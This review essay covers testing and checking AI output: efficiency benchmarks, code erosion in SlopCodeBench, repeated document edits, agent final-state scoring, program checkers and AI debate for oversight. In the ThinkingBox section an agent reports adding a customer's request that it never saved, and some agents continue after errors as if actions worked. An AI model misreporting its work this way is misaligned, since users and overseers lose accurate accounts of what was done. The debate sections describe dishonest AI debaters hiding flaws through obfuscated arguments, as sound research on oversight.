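Most tests of efficiency compare running times on a fixed set of inputs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, covers several. In one test of 42 models on interview-style problems, the models' programs were generally slower than the reference solutions. In another, models fell further behind human experts in Java, C++ and Go than in Python, Ruby and JavaScript.

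Recent models are much better at writing correct programs, which makes differences in how fast those programs run stand out. In *PerfArena* (2026), 12 models passed more than 90% of one set of problems, but correct programs from the slowest model took on average 1.6 times as long to run as those from GPT-6 Astra. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) tested 16 models on 1,000 data-science tasks, and the models that wrote correct programs most often were not the ones whose programs ran fastest. A buyer who chooses a model by its pass rate may therefore get slower code.

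An average ratio such as 1.6 doesn't show whether the slowdown grows with input size, though. A program that is 1.6 times slower at every size is a nuisance, but if the ratio is 1.6 on the benchmark's inputs because running time has begun to grow quadratically, the program will be far slower on inputs a hundred times larger.

The inputs may also be too easy. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) examines benchmarks in which every task has a known faster solution. On these benchmarks, AI-written programs often run about as fast as the ordinary solution, or slower. The programs may be no better, or the inputs may be too easy to show a difference. Yang and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. A simple function that calls itself twice needs only 5 calls to find the third number, too few for a test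 to show that it is slower than a loop. To find the fortieth, the function needs about 331 million calls, while the loop needs at most 40 steps.

Efficiency tests can also miss slowdowns that come from how the parts of a program work together. According to *PerfCodeBench* (2026), most of these tests still use self-contained algorithm problems. *PerfCodeBench* offers tasks from larger systems, with expert solutions for comparison. A benchmark of separate algorithms would not have caught the AI-written database's failure to use its index.

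### Testing compilers for code that they make worse

A compiler can also make a program slow, as the AI-written compiler did with SQLite. *CLower* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests compilers for *pessimization*, where the optimizing stage adds needless instructions. To know how much work the compiled program should do, the tool generates random C programs in which it controls how often the code reads or writes each global variable. It then runs the compiled version and counts these accesses, and any extra ones must come from the compiler.

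In one example, the source code checks a variable once, but GCC's optimized version reads it from memory three times. The researchers reported 21 such bugs in GCC and two in Clang, another compiler. GCC's developers confirmed 16 and fixed seven. Later optimizations often hide these bugs by removing the extra instructions. Many of the bugs that appeared in recent versions had been hidden for about two years on average.

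These are constant factors, so bugs of this kind cannot explain the AI-written compiler's slowest query. But testers could also check growth rates by establishing the correct amount of work in advance. A tester could compile the same program with a trusted compiler and a new one, then count how often each loop runs at several input sizes. The counts should match, except where a compiler has legitimately restructured a loop. If the ratio of the new compiler's counts to the trusted compiler's rose with input size, the tester could detect a changed growth rate on tables far too small to cause a noticeable delay.

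### Growth that begins beyond the largest test

No finite set of runs can prove a growth rate. If the largest test has N items, a program that switches to a slower method at N + 1 will produce the same measurements as one that never does. Java's quicksort is a mild example, and the PostgreSQL and SQLite queries that slow down suddenly once a list passes a certain length are more serious ones. A doubling series will show a sudden jump in the ratio only if it passes such a threshold, and a few more runs can then locate the threshold.

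A programmer who knows the largest input a program will have to handle can test at that size instead of extrapolating. If there is no natural maximum, the programmer can set one and have the program reject anything larger. Testing at the maximum size shows how many computing resources typical inputs need, but not how many the worst ones need, because even a single size has far too many inputs to try.

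The search methods can therefore prove that a problem exists, but not that none does. One input that takes quadratic time is proof, but a search that finds none may have stopped too early or started in the wrong place. Burnim and colleagues describe their method as giving a lower bound on the worst case. Methods that analyze the code without running it can give an upper bound for inputs of every size, but the bound may be far above what users experience. For example, trend-prof exposed a list-walking bug in a C analysis program whose algorithm is cubic in the worst case, yet the program's running time on real code grew more slowly than n². When the upper bound from the code matches the growth rate of a slow input found by search, the tester knows the worst-case growth rate.

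## The view that damage builds up in the work itself

Most evaluations start every case from clean material, so on this view they miss failures caused by an AI system's own earlier work on the same program, document or database. The damage is in the files, so it remains even if the model has no memory of causing it. Self-conditioning, by contrast, works through the model's context.

### Agents that extend their own code

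The most direct test of this view on code is *SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark by Orlanski, Roy and colleagues that first appeared in March 2026. It gives coding agents 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new requirement and the files it produced at the previous one, but not the earlier conversation.

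In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code. The first version has to handle only Python. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. The requirements describe only what the program should do, and the tests stay hidden, so the agent gets no hints about a good internal structure.

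The latest results cover 15 models. The newest, GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7, have since been superseded. No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. The tests at each checkpoint include those from earlier checkpoints, so a mistake that the agent never repairs keeps counting against it. When only the tests for the newest requirement counted, GPT 5.5 passed at 28.1% of checkpoints, or 55 in all. A benchmark that ran only those tests would have missed the failures at 26 of the 55, where the program failed on an older requirement that the agent had either never met or later broken.

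### How the benchmark measures decline

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code in two ways that do not depend on whether it works. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. The complexity of a function is the number of independent routes through it, which is roughly one more than the number of yes-or-no decisions it contains. Each function then gets a mass:

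mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the total mass of the functions whose complexity is above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions.

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions of 25 lines with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones have 4 × √25 = 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 50%. An agent can then add a feature in two ways, both of which may pass the same tests. If it adds the feature to the large function, which grows to 144 lines and a complexity of 30, erosion rises to 360/560, or 64%. If it writes three more small functions instead, erosion falls to 200/460, or 43%.

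The other measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines in the program.

Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, the main function of Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The agent started with a standard routine for reading command-line options but later replaced it with its own loop, in which each of seven options had two nearly identical branches. Copying of this kind accounted for most of the rise in verbosity. Duplication grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns barely changed.

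### Human code also decays

To see whether this is normal, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby programs to major frameworks, using up to 30 changes from each project's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
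| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The rises per step are hard to compare because a checkpoint always adds a feature to a young program, while a change to a human project may be a one-line repair to ten-year-old code. The last row is more informative. If erosion drifted up and down at random, it would rise in about half of all histories, so 53% suggests that the human projects have only a slight tendency to get worse by this measure, whereas the agents' programs have a clear one. Even so, young programs may erode faster whoever writes them, so a fairer comparison would use human projects in their first few weeks.

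### Cleaner code at the start, but the same decline

A simple remedy would be to ask for better code. Orlanski and colleagues tried two sets of instructions on three models. One listed wasteful habits to avoid, and the other required a written plan before any code. The list had the larger effect on erosion:

| Model | Erosion without the list | Erosion with it | Checkpoints passed without it | Checkpoints passed with it |
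|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The programs started out cleaner but then declined at much the same rate, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The one exception was GPT 5.4 with the list of habits to avoid, whose code was cleaner at the end than at the start. Both sets of instructions raised costs by about 12% on average.

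Programmers usually reply to results like these that teams deal with decay by refactoring, which means reorganizing working code without changing what it does. Teams also review each other's changes and rerun old tests after every change. The agents in this experiment had no reviewer and no separate round of refactoring, and they never saw the tests, whereas the agents that wrote the C compiler could run theirs at any time. The results therefore describe unsupervised agents. Repeating the experiment with a refactoring session after every second checkpoint would show whether the decline can be reversed and how much work that would take.

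### Whether eroded code fails later

Erosion matters to users only if it eventually makes programs fail or cost more to change. Orlanski and colleagues tested whether erosion at one checkpoint predicted the pass rate and cost at the next. Its correlation with the pass rate was practically zero (−0.018), and its correlation with cost was weak (0.167). The number of lines in the program predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. The researchers also tried other complexity thresholds and ways of measuring size, but the best variant reached only −0.136 for the pass rate.

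*SlopCodeBench* therefore does not show that eroded code causes functional failure. The experiment with instructions gives no sign of it either. The extra instructions more than halved GPT 5.5's erosion, but the model passed fewer checkpoints, perhaps because the instructions distracted it from the requirements.

Performance did get worse as the problems went on. The share of checkpoints at which agents passed the core tests, which cover the behavior that the requirements explicitly describe, fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, and the cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. The state of the code may be to blame, but later requirements may also be harder, and a larger program takes longer to read whatever its quality. To separate these causes, a tester could give the same late requirement to two agents, one starting from the eroded program and the other from a well-organized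 program that does the same things. Runs of three to eight checkpoints may also be too short for bad structure to do much harm. Orlanski and colleagues cite research on conventional software that associates structural decay with higher maintenance costs and slower changes, but such an association doesn't separate the causes either.

The measures are also only proxies for what a programmer means by bad code. Opus 4.6 has a verbosity of 0.32 on the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, but 0.44 in the paper. The leaderboard checks for more than 200 patterns instead of 137, so the scores probably differ because of the rules, not the code. GPT 5.5 scores 0.27 on the leaderboard and 0.32 in the paper, so the gap between the two models is 0.05 under the leaderboard's rules and 0.12 under the paper's. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though a fall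 from 0.49 to 0.21 is probably real.

### Repeated edits to documents

The edit-and-reverse test that Laban and colleagues used avoids the problem of proxies because it compares each document with its original. The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each kind of document. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them at 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not lower it. General-purpose measures of similarity, including the judgment of an AI model, captured at most a quarter of the variation in these scores.

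The losses accumulated, but not in the way that simple multiplication would predict. GPT 5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content after one edit and its reversal. If each later round had done the same proportional damage, ten rounds would have left

0.943¹⁰ ≈ 56%

The model actually preserved 71.5%. In a separate experiment with 50 rounds, it preserved 58.7%, where multiplication predicts about 5%. The loss kept growing, but more and more slowly. One likely reason is that documents and edits differ in difficulty. About 45% of GPT 5.4's runs got through ten rounds without a drop of ten points or more, while others were badly damaged early on and had less left to lose in later rounds.

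Ten times as many rounds caused only five times the loss, so this damage accumulates without strictly compounding when measured by the average score. A short test is still misleading, because a tester might accept a loss of 5.7%, but few people would accept 28.5%.

Other weaknesses were also easier to see in long runs. With each extra 1,000 tokens of document length, GPT 5.4 lost a further 0.7 points after one round and 3.6 points after ten. Irrelevant files in the same folder lowered its score by 0.4 points after one round and 6.3 after ten, so this effect did grow faster than the number of rounds. The same was true for GPT 5.2, but for GPT 5.1 the effect only doubled. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it. Altered content is probably harder for a busy person to notice, because the document still has the right length and shape.

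Laban and colleagues found that all four models they tested did somewhat worse when they could read and write files and run code. GPT 5.4's final score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. With these tools, a model can change one line without rewriting the whole file, but the models often rewrote whole files anyway. They also read more text when they used tools.

The researchers later replied to discussion of their paper in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe the benchmark as a stress test with little human intervention and simple tools, and say commercial products can limit the damage with repeated checks and specialized software. This is plausible, particularly for deletions, which a program can often find by comparing the document before and after an edit. The post does not measure how much these safeguards help. It reports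 that Python code lost less than 1% of its content on average, so the damage depends heavily on the type of file.

### Scoring the state that a job leaves behind

Many evaluations of agents score individual actions, for example by checking that the agent called the right tool with valid values. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a case that looks successful in the transcript. A customer asks a travel agent's AI system for a quiet hotel room. The system looks up the booking and tells the customer it has added the request, but the special requests field in the database is still empty, and the customer finds out on arrival.

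An agent can also make a valid change to the wrong record. A call that cancels booking 4412 may be correctly formed and go through without an error, even though the customer asked to cancel booking 4421. A tester can find the mistake only by comparing the records with what the customer wanted.

ThinkingBox makes this comparison by starting every attempt from known records, letting the agent work with a simulated customer, and checking the final records against the expected ones. An agent may take any route to the right result, but it fails if it leaves out a required change or makes an extra one. Scoring the order of the tool calls would fail an agent that found a shorter route and could pass one that followed the expected route but used the wrong booking. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of 224 office tasks, also scores agents by how they change the final state.

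Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks and sorted the failed runs by their main fault:

| Main fault | Average share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| a tool error or failed lookup from which the agent did not recover | 77.5% |
| a change that went through but was wrong | 12.1% |
| an incomplete or contradictory reply | 7.9% |
| no attempt at the required change | 2.5% |

The second row is the clearest case of a failure that checking tool calls would miss, because the call succeeded but the database was still wrong. The first row may include more of these failures, since each run went into only one category and an agent sometimes carried on after an error as if the action had worked.

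Newer models make far fewer silent mistakes of this kind. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, report results for more models on the same tasks. For o3-pro, an older model, wrong changes made up 27.8% of failures, or about 22% of all runs. For Claude Opus 5, they made up 2.0% of failures. It failed 33.5% of its runs, so the share of all runs is

0.335 × 0.020 ≈ 0.7%

A rate this low can still cause trouble in a database that many jobs share. If an agent handles 100 similar requests and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one silent wrong change is about 49%. ThinkingBox cannot show what happens after that, because it restores the original records before every attempt. Resetting makes the results comparable, but no agent ever has to work with a booking it damaged in an earlier attempt. Final-state scoring finds the damage from one job, but to measure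 how damage accumulates, a tester must start each job with the records the previous job left.

### Errors passed between agents

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's starting point within a single job. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) plants one false statement in the instructions of the first agent and counts how many agents adopt it. In chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, the error spreads one agent at a time. Repeated exposure makes adoption more likely. If an agent has a 30% chance of accepting an error from any one colleague, and four colleagues independently repeat it, the chance rises to

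1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

The most widely quoted figures on this subject come from a larger experiment, reported in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), and are easy to misread. The experiment compared a single agent with four ways of organizing several agents, on six benchmarks and with nine models that developers have since replaced. In the *independent* arrangement, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In the *centralized* arrangement, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results. In the *decentralized* arrangement, agents discuss the work as equals. The *hybrid* arrangement has both a lead agent and some discussion.

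Kim and colleagues define error amplification in two ways. The task-level measure is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The trace-level measure is an estimate, based on the text the agents produce, of how much extra work results from failures of coordination. The third column below is calculated from the average success rates in the second:

| Arrangement | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent | Trace-level amplification |
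|---|---|---|---|
| one agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The figure of 17.2 does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so a group that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the task-level measure at about 1.1 to 1.3. After they controlled for other features of each arrangement, trace-level amplification had no statistically significant effect on success. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) adds that Kim and colleagues' model does not separate the effect of the arrangement from that of task size.

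The experiment supports the modest claim that checking limits the spread of errors. With independent agents, 24.1% of the errors or outputs the researchers examined involved leaving out something already established.

The figure was 8.3% with a lead agent to check the work. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. The hybrid arrangement was more complicated and had a much higher rate of misunderstandings between agents (12.4%, against 1.8% with a lead agent alone).

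Checking helped with only some kinds of task. On financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and the market separately, the centralized arrangement raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each move depends on the one before, it cut the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%, and independent agents reached 17.0%. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. The group split the same job among a researcher, an inventory checker and a crafter, although only the crafter's work was necessary. Every arrangement was limited to the same total amount of text, so each message between agents left less for the task.

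## The view that large outputs must be checked and not sampled

Tests on sample tasks show how well a system usually works. On this view, that is not enough when one bad part can ruin the whole, so someone must check all of the actual output before using it. Few people have time to read a million lines, but complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems require, offers some checkers that need very little computing. A *checker* is a procedure that decides whether a given output is right, ideally with much less computing than it took to produce.

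### Why spot checks miss a single error

Suppose a program of a million lines contains one bad line. A reviewer who reads 1,000 lines at random has a 0.1% chance of seeing it, and would have to read 950,000 for a 95% chance. Sampling works much better when errors are common. If 1% of the lines are bad, 300 random lines will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A spot check therefore gives a fair estimate of the share of bad lines, which is useful for a batch of separate jobs but not for a program that one bad line can break.

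A small error in a legal document can also do serious damage. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) mentions misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

### Checking a matrix product

In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check one common calculation without repeating it. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. (Faster methods exist, but all the known ones still take clearly more than n² steps.) Suppose that a program multiplies A by B and returns C:

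| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 | 5 6 | 19 22 |
| 3 4 | 7 8 | 43 51 |

The last number should be 50. To check C, the tester does the following:

1. Choose a random column r of zeros and ones, here (1, 1).
2. Multiply B by r, which gives (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15).
3. Multiply A by the result, which gives (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93).
4. Multiply C by r, which gives (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94).

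If C were the true product, the last two results would always agree. They differ, so C is wrong. The column (0, 1) would also have exposed the error, but (0, 0) and (1, 0) would have missed it because they multiply the faulty column of C by zero.

The chance of missing an error is at most one half for matrices of any size. Suppose that C has an error somewhere in its column j. Group the possible choices of r into pairs that differ only in their j-th entry. Switching that entry from 0 to 1 adds column j of C to one result and column j of the true product to the other. Those two columns differ, so if the results agreed before the switch, they disagree after it. At least one member of every pair therefore exposes the error. Twenty independent trials all miss it with a probability of at most

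(1/2)²⁰ = 1 / 1,048,576

Each trial takes about 3n² multiplications. For matrices with 10,000 rows, 20 trials take 6 billion, while the schoolbook method takes a trillion. With 6 billion multiplications, a tester could instead recompute 600,000 of the 100 million numbers in C, and would have a 0.6% chance of finding the error if only one number were wrong. Twenty trials take n/60 times fewer multiplications than the schoolbook method, so the check is pointless for matrices with fewer than 60 rows and becomes more worthwhile as they grow.

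The program must not have access to r before it returns C, or it could return a wrong C that passes. The arithmetic also has to be exact. If the numbers are rounded, the tester has to allow small differences and can miss an error that falls within that tolerance, as happened with the AI-written graphics program that added up only half of a column.

### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, generalized the idea. Their *program checker* receives a program, an input and the program's answer to it, and may also run the program on other inputs. It has to meet two conditions, each with a probability as close to 1 as the tester likes:

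- If the program is right on every input, the checker accepts the answer.
- If the answer to this input is wrong, the checker rejects it.

If a program's answer is right but the program fails on other inputs, the checker may either accept the answer or report a bug. The checker must also be simpler than any known way of solving the problem, so that it can't repeat the program's mistakes. A research grant description on Grantome places program checking between proving a program correct, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

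A well-known example is a program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. If the program returns "yes", the checker can use further queries to find the matching, then confirm it link by link. A "no" comes with no matching to inspect, so the checker secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its labels and runs the program to see whether the result matches the first network. If the networks differ, a correct program returns "yes" exactly when the checker picked the first. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no trace of which one the checker picked, so the program gives the expected answer only half the time. A wrong "no" therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

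Neither check extrapolates from small cases. A tester who applies Freivalds' method to a matrix with 10,000 rows examines that matrix, and the error bound holds even if nobody has run the program on a smaller one. Unlike conformance testing, the method does not require the tester to know how many hidden states the program has.

### Correcting a program that is usually right

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed in 1990 that a tester can sometimes go further and get right answers from a faulty program. Their simplest case is a *linear* function, which means that for any two inputs

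f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

For example, take arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 100, where counting starts again at 0 after 100, as hours do on a clock. A program P should multiply its input by 7. The *linearity test* has three steps:

1. Choose two inputs x and y at random, say 20 and 90.
2. Run the program on x, y and x + y. The sum 110 wraps round to 9, and a correct program returns 39, 24 and 63.
3. Reject the program unless the first two answers add up to the third. Here 39 + 24 = 63, so the program passes.

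Moshkovitz (2016), in *Linearity Testing*, notes that a linearity test needs at least three runs of the program. For functions of strings of bits, Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues show in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* that the chance of rejection is at least the share of inputs on which the program differs from the nearest linear function. If that share is 10%, the probability that a hundred trials all miss the problem is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

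A program can pass and still be wrong on the one input that matters. Suppose that P always gives the wrong answer for 13. To find 7 × 13 anyway, the tester picks a random number r, say 40, and calculates

P(13 + 40) − P(40) = 68 − 78 = −10

which wraps round to 91, the right answer. The tester repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result. Both 53 and 40 were as likely as any other number to come up, so if P is wrong on 1% of inputs, each attempt fails at most 2% of the time. The majority of five attempts is then wrong at most about once in 13,000 times. (A program that multiplied by 8 would also pass the linearity test, so the tester should use the same method to confirm that P turns 1 into 7.) Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains how to make both the test and the correction as reliable as the user wants at reasonable cost.

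Step-by-step voting asks a model the same question repeatedly, so it fails where the model is always wrong. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's method instead asks different questions and works out the answer from the replies. This requires an exact rule connecting each answer to the answers to other questions, which many calculations have but the clauses of a contract do not.

### Making one error show in many places

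A *probabilistically checkable proof* makes sampling work by rewriting a proof so that a single error affects a large share of it. One simple way to rewrite a string of bits is to list, for every possible selection of positions, whether the bits there add up to an even number (0) or an odd one (1). Here are the lists for 101 and 100:

| Positions added | none | 1 | 2 | 1, 2 | 3 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
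|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The strings differ in one of their three bits, but the lists differ in four of their eight entries. Any two different strings give lists that differ in exactly half their entries, even if the strings are a million bits long and differ in only one bit.

The person who supplies the proof might hand over a list that does not come from any string. A genuine list is a linear function, so the verifier can run the linearity test on it and then use self-correction to read individual entries reliably. To check the proof itself, the verifier writes the rules that its steps must obey as equations and adds up a random selection of them. If even one equation is false, the sum comes out wrong half the time, for the same reason that Freivalds' check works. (The full construction needs a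 second list, for products of pairs of bits.)

The lists are far too long to use, since a proof of 300 bits would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Better encodings keep the length manageable by replacing linear functions with polynomials. *Linearity Testing* (Moshkovitz and Minton, 2010) describes a weak version of the main theorem, in which the verifier reads a tiny part of the encoded proof, always accepts a correct one, and accepts a supposed proof of a false statement at most 99% of the time. Repeating the check 1,000 times independently reduces the chance of accepting a false statement to about 1 in 23,000. In the strongest versions, three random bits are enough for each check.

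These methods require a precise definition of what counts as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems are false for computations that depend on answers from a "black box" whose rules nobody can write down. Human judgment is a black box in this sense, so a legal contract or a business plan can't be encoded in the way these methods need.

### Long arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

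In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to check work that depends on human judgment. Two AI systems debate whether an answer is right, narrowing their dispute until it concerns one small claim that a person can judge. If the main claim is false, at least one of the claims supporting it must be false, and the honest debater can trace the error through them. A dispute over a million steps needs only about 20 rounds if each round halves it.

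In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described trials of the idea with human debaters and reported a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater can often make an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that both sides know is wrong although neither can say where.

The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but no known method factors such numbers quickly. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the opponent splits the chosen range again. After 20 rounds, the honest debater has about a one in a million chance of having picked the false claim every time.

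Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that a missing factor therefore proves nothing. They found no similar reply for the physics questions in their trials. To build an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a relevant claim that is about 50% likely to be true if the debater's answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. The debater doesn't know which claims are false, so cross-examination can't reveal them. Honest arguments looked fairly similar. Two of them had around 30 claims each when less than half complete, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of the simplest claims before siding with the honest debater.

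Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or if it is so robust that it is wrong only when it contains many flaws. Probabilistically checkable proofs are designed to be robust in this way, but ordinary reasoning often isn't.

### Writing out every step

*Doubly-efficient debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method, prevents obfuscation by making one debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent then names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A correct argument has no wrong step to name, and an honest opponent can find the mistake in an incorrect one by redoing the work. The number of human judgments stays constant as the argument gets longer, while the debaters' effort grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

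People disagree, so a second version works with probabilities. In the paper's example, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because its methods are flawed. The system has to estimate what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, say three-quarters. If the opponent objects, human raters read the study, and the system wins if about that share of them agree that it is flawed.

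If a task depends on a million judgments and every estimate is off by one in a million, these small errors can add up to a completely different final result. The proof therefore assumes that, for some limit K, if no judgment's probability changes by more than a small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgments grows with K squared, so for a million steps the method saves work only if K is far below 1,000. Even at K = 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million human judgments of the disputed step, though a tighter analysis could presumably reduce that number greatly.

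The method also assumes that debaters can predict human judgments very accurately and that those judgments are right. But its most demanding requirement is a written argument that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation can be short in the form an AI system uses but impossibly long in a form people can judge. For example, an argument that RSA-2048 has no factor below X would require a separate step for every possible factor.

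### Estimating the chance of a flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) return to arguments that nobody writes out in full, but require less of the second debater, the estimator. The first debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator only has to give the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and divides that claim further. At the end, a person judges the last claim. The prover earns points only for correctly predicting whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low.

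Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which that estimate is only 10 percentage points too high. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in another round, the error falls to about one point. Hiding the flaw therefore gains the prover very little.

Honest provers can also lose, because the estimator can assign low probabilities to true claims. To protect them, the proof assumes that the argument is *stable*. If each supporting claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs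 every one of 100 claims to be true is much less stable, with a ρ of 100.

This assumption excludes much of the work in which small errors compound. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is

1 / ρᵈ⁺¹

where d is the number of levels of division. For a calculation of a million steps that all have to be right, repeated halving takes 20 levels and ρ is 2, so the guaranteed reward is about one two-millionth of a point. In training, random variation would swamp a difference that small. The method promises real savings when a conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence that can partly replace each other, and hardly any when one wrong step ruins the result.

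The method may reject a true argument that is unstable, but an honest estimator can still defeat false arguments. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who then joined as authors found and corrected the error. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) tries to do without the second debater by adapting single-prover proof systems to computations that consult a black box.

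### Seventeen million lines without an error

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. If each line had a one in a million chance of containing an error, independently of the others, the chance of no error in the whole proof would be

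(1 − 1/1,000,000)^17,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁷ ≈ 1 in 24 million

At the same rate, a proof of 1,000 lines would be free of errors 99.9% of the time.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* does this checking. It accepts a step only if the step follows by those rules from steps it has already accepted, so a mistake at step 5,000 can't pass unnoticed into step 5,001. A proof of any length is therefore as reliable as the kernel.

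The day after the release, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds: the Lean statement of the hypothesis is correct, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and several independent proof checkers accept the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checker con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds with 64 parallel threads, and nanoda took about 28 minutes with 80. The proof fills 61.6 gigabytes in the form that the checkers read.

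People had to judge only a tiny part of this material. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, two of the 175,187 files contain everything the project claims to prove. The statement of the hypothesis is a few lines long and comes from Mathlib, Lean's standard library, where specialists had already examined it. The hypothesis is that every zero of a certain function has a real part of one half, except the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

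Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the checks on other computers and also confirmed a version of about 76,000 lines that appeared five days after the first. At one error per million lines, an unchecked proof of that length would be right about 93% of the time. Shortening an unchecked proof therefore makes it much more likely to be right, but length doesn't affect certainty when a computer checks every step.

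### When the checker is wrong

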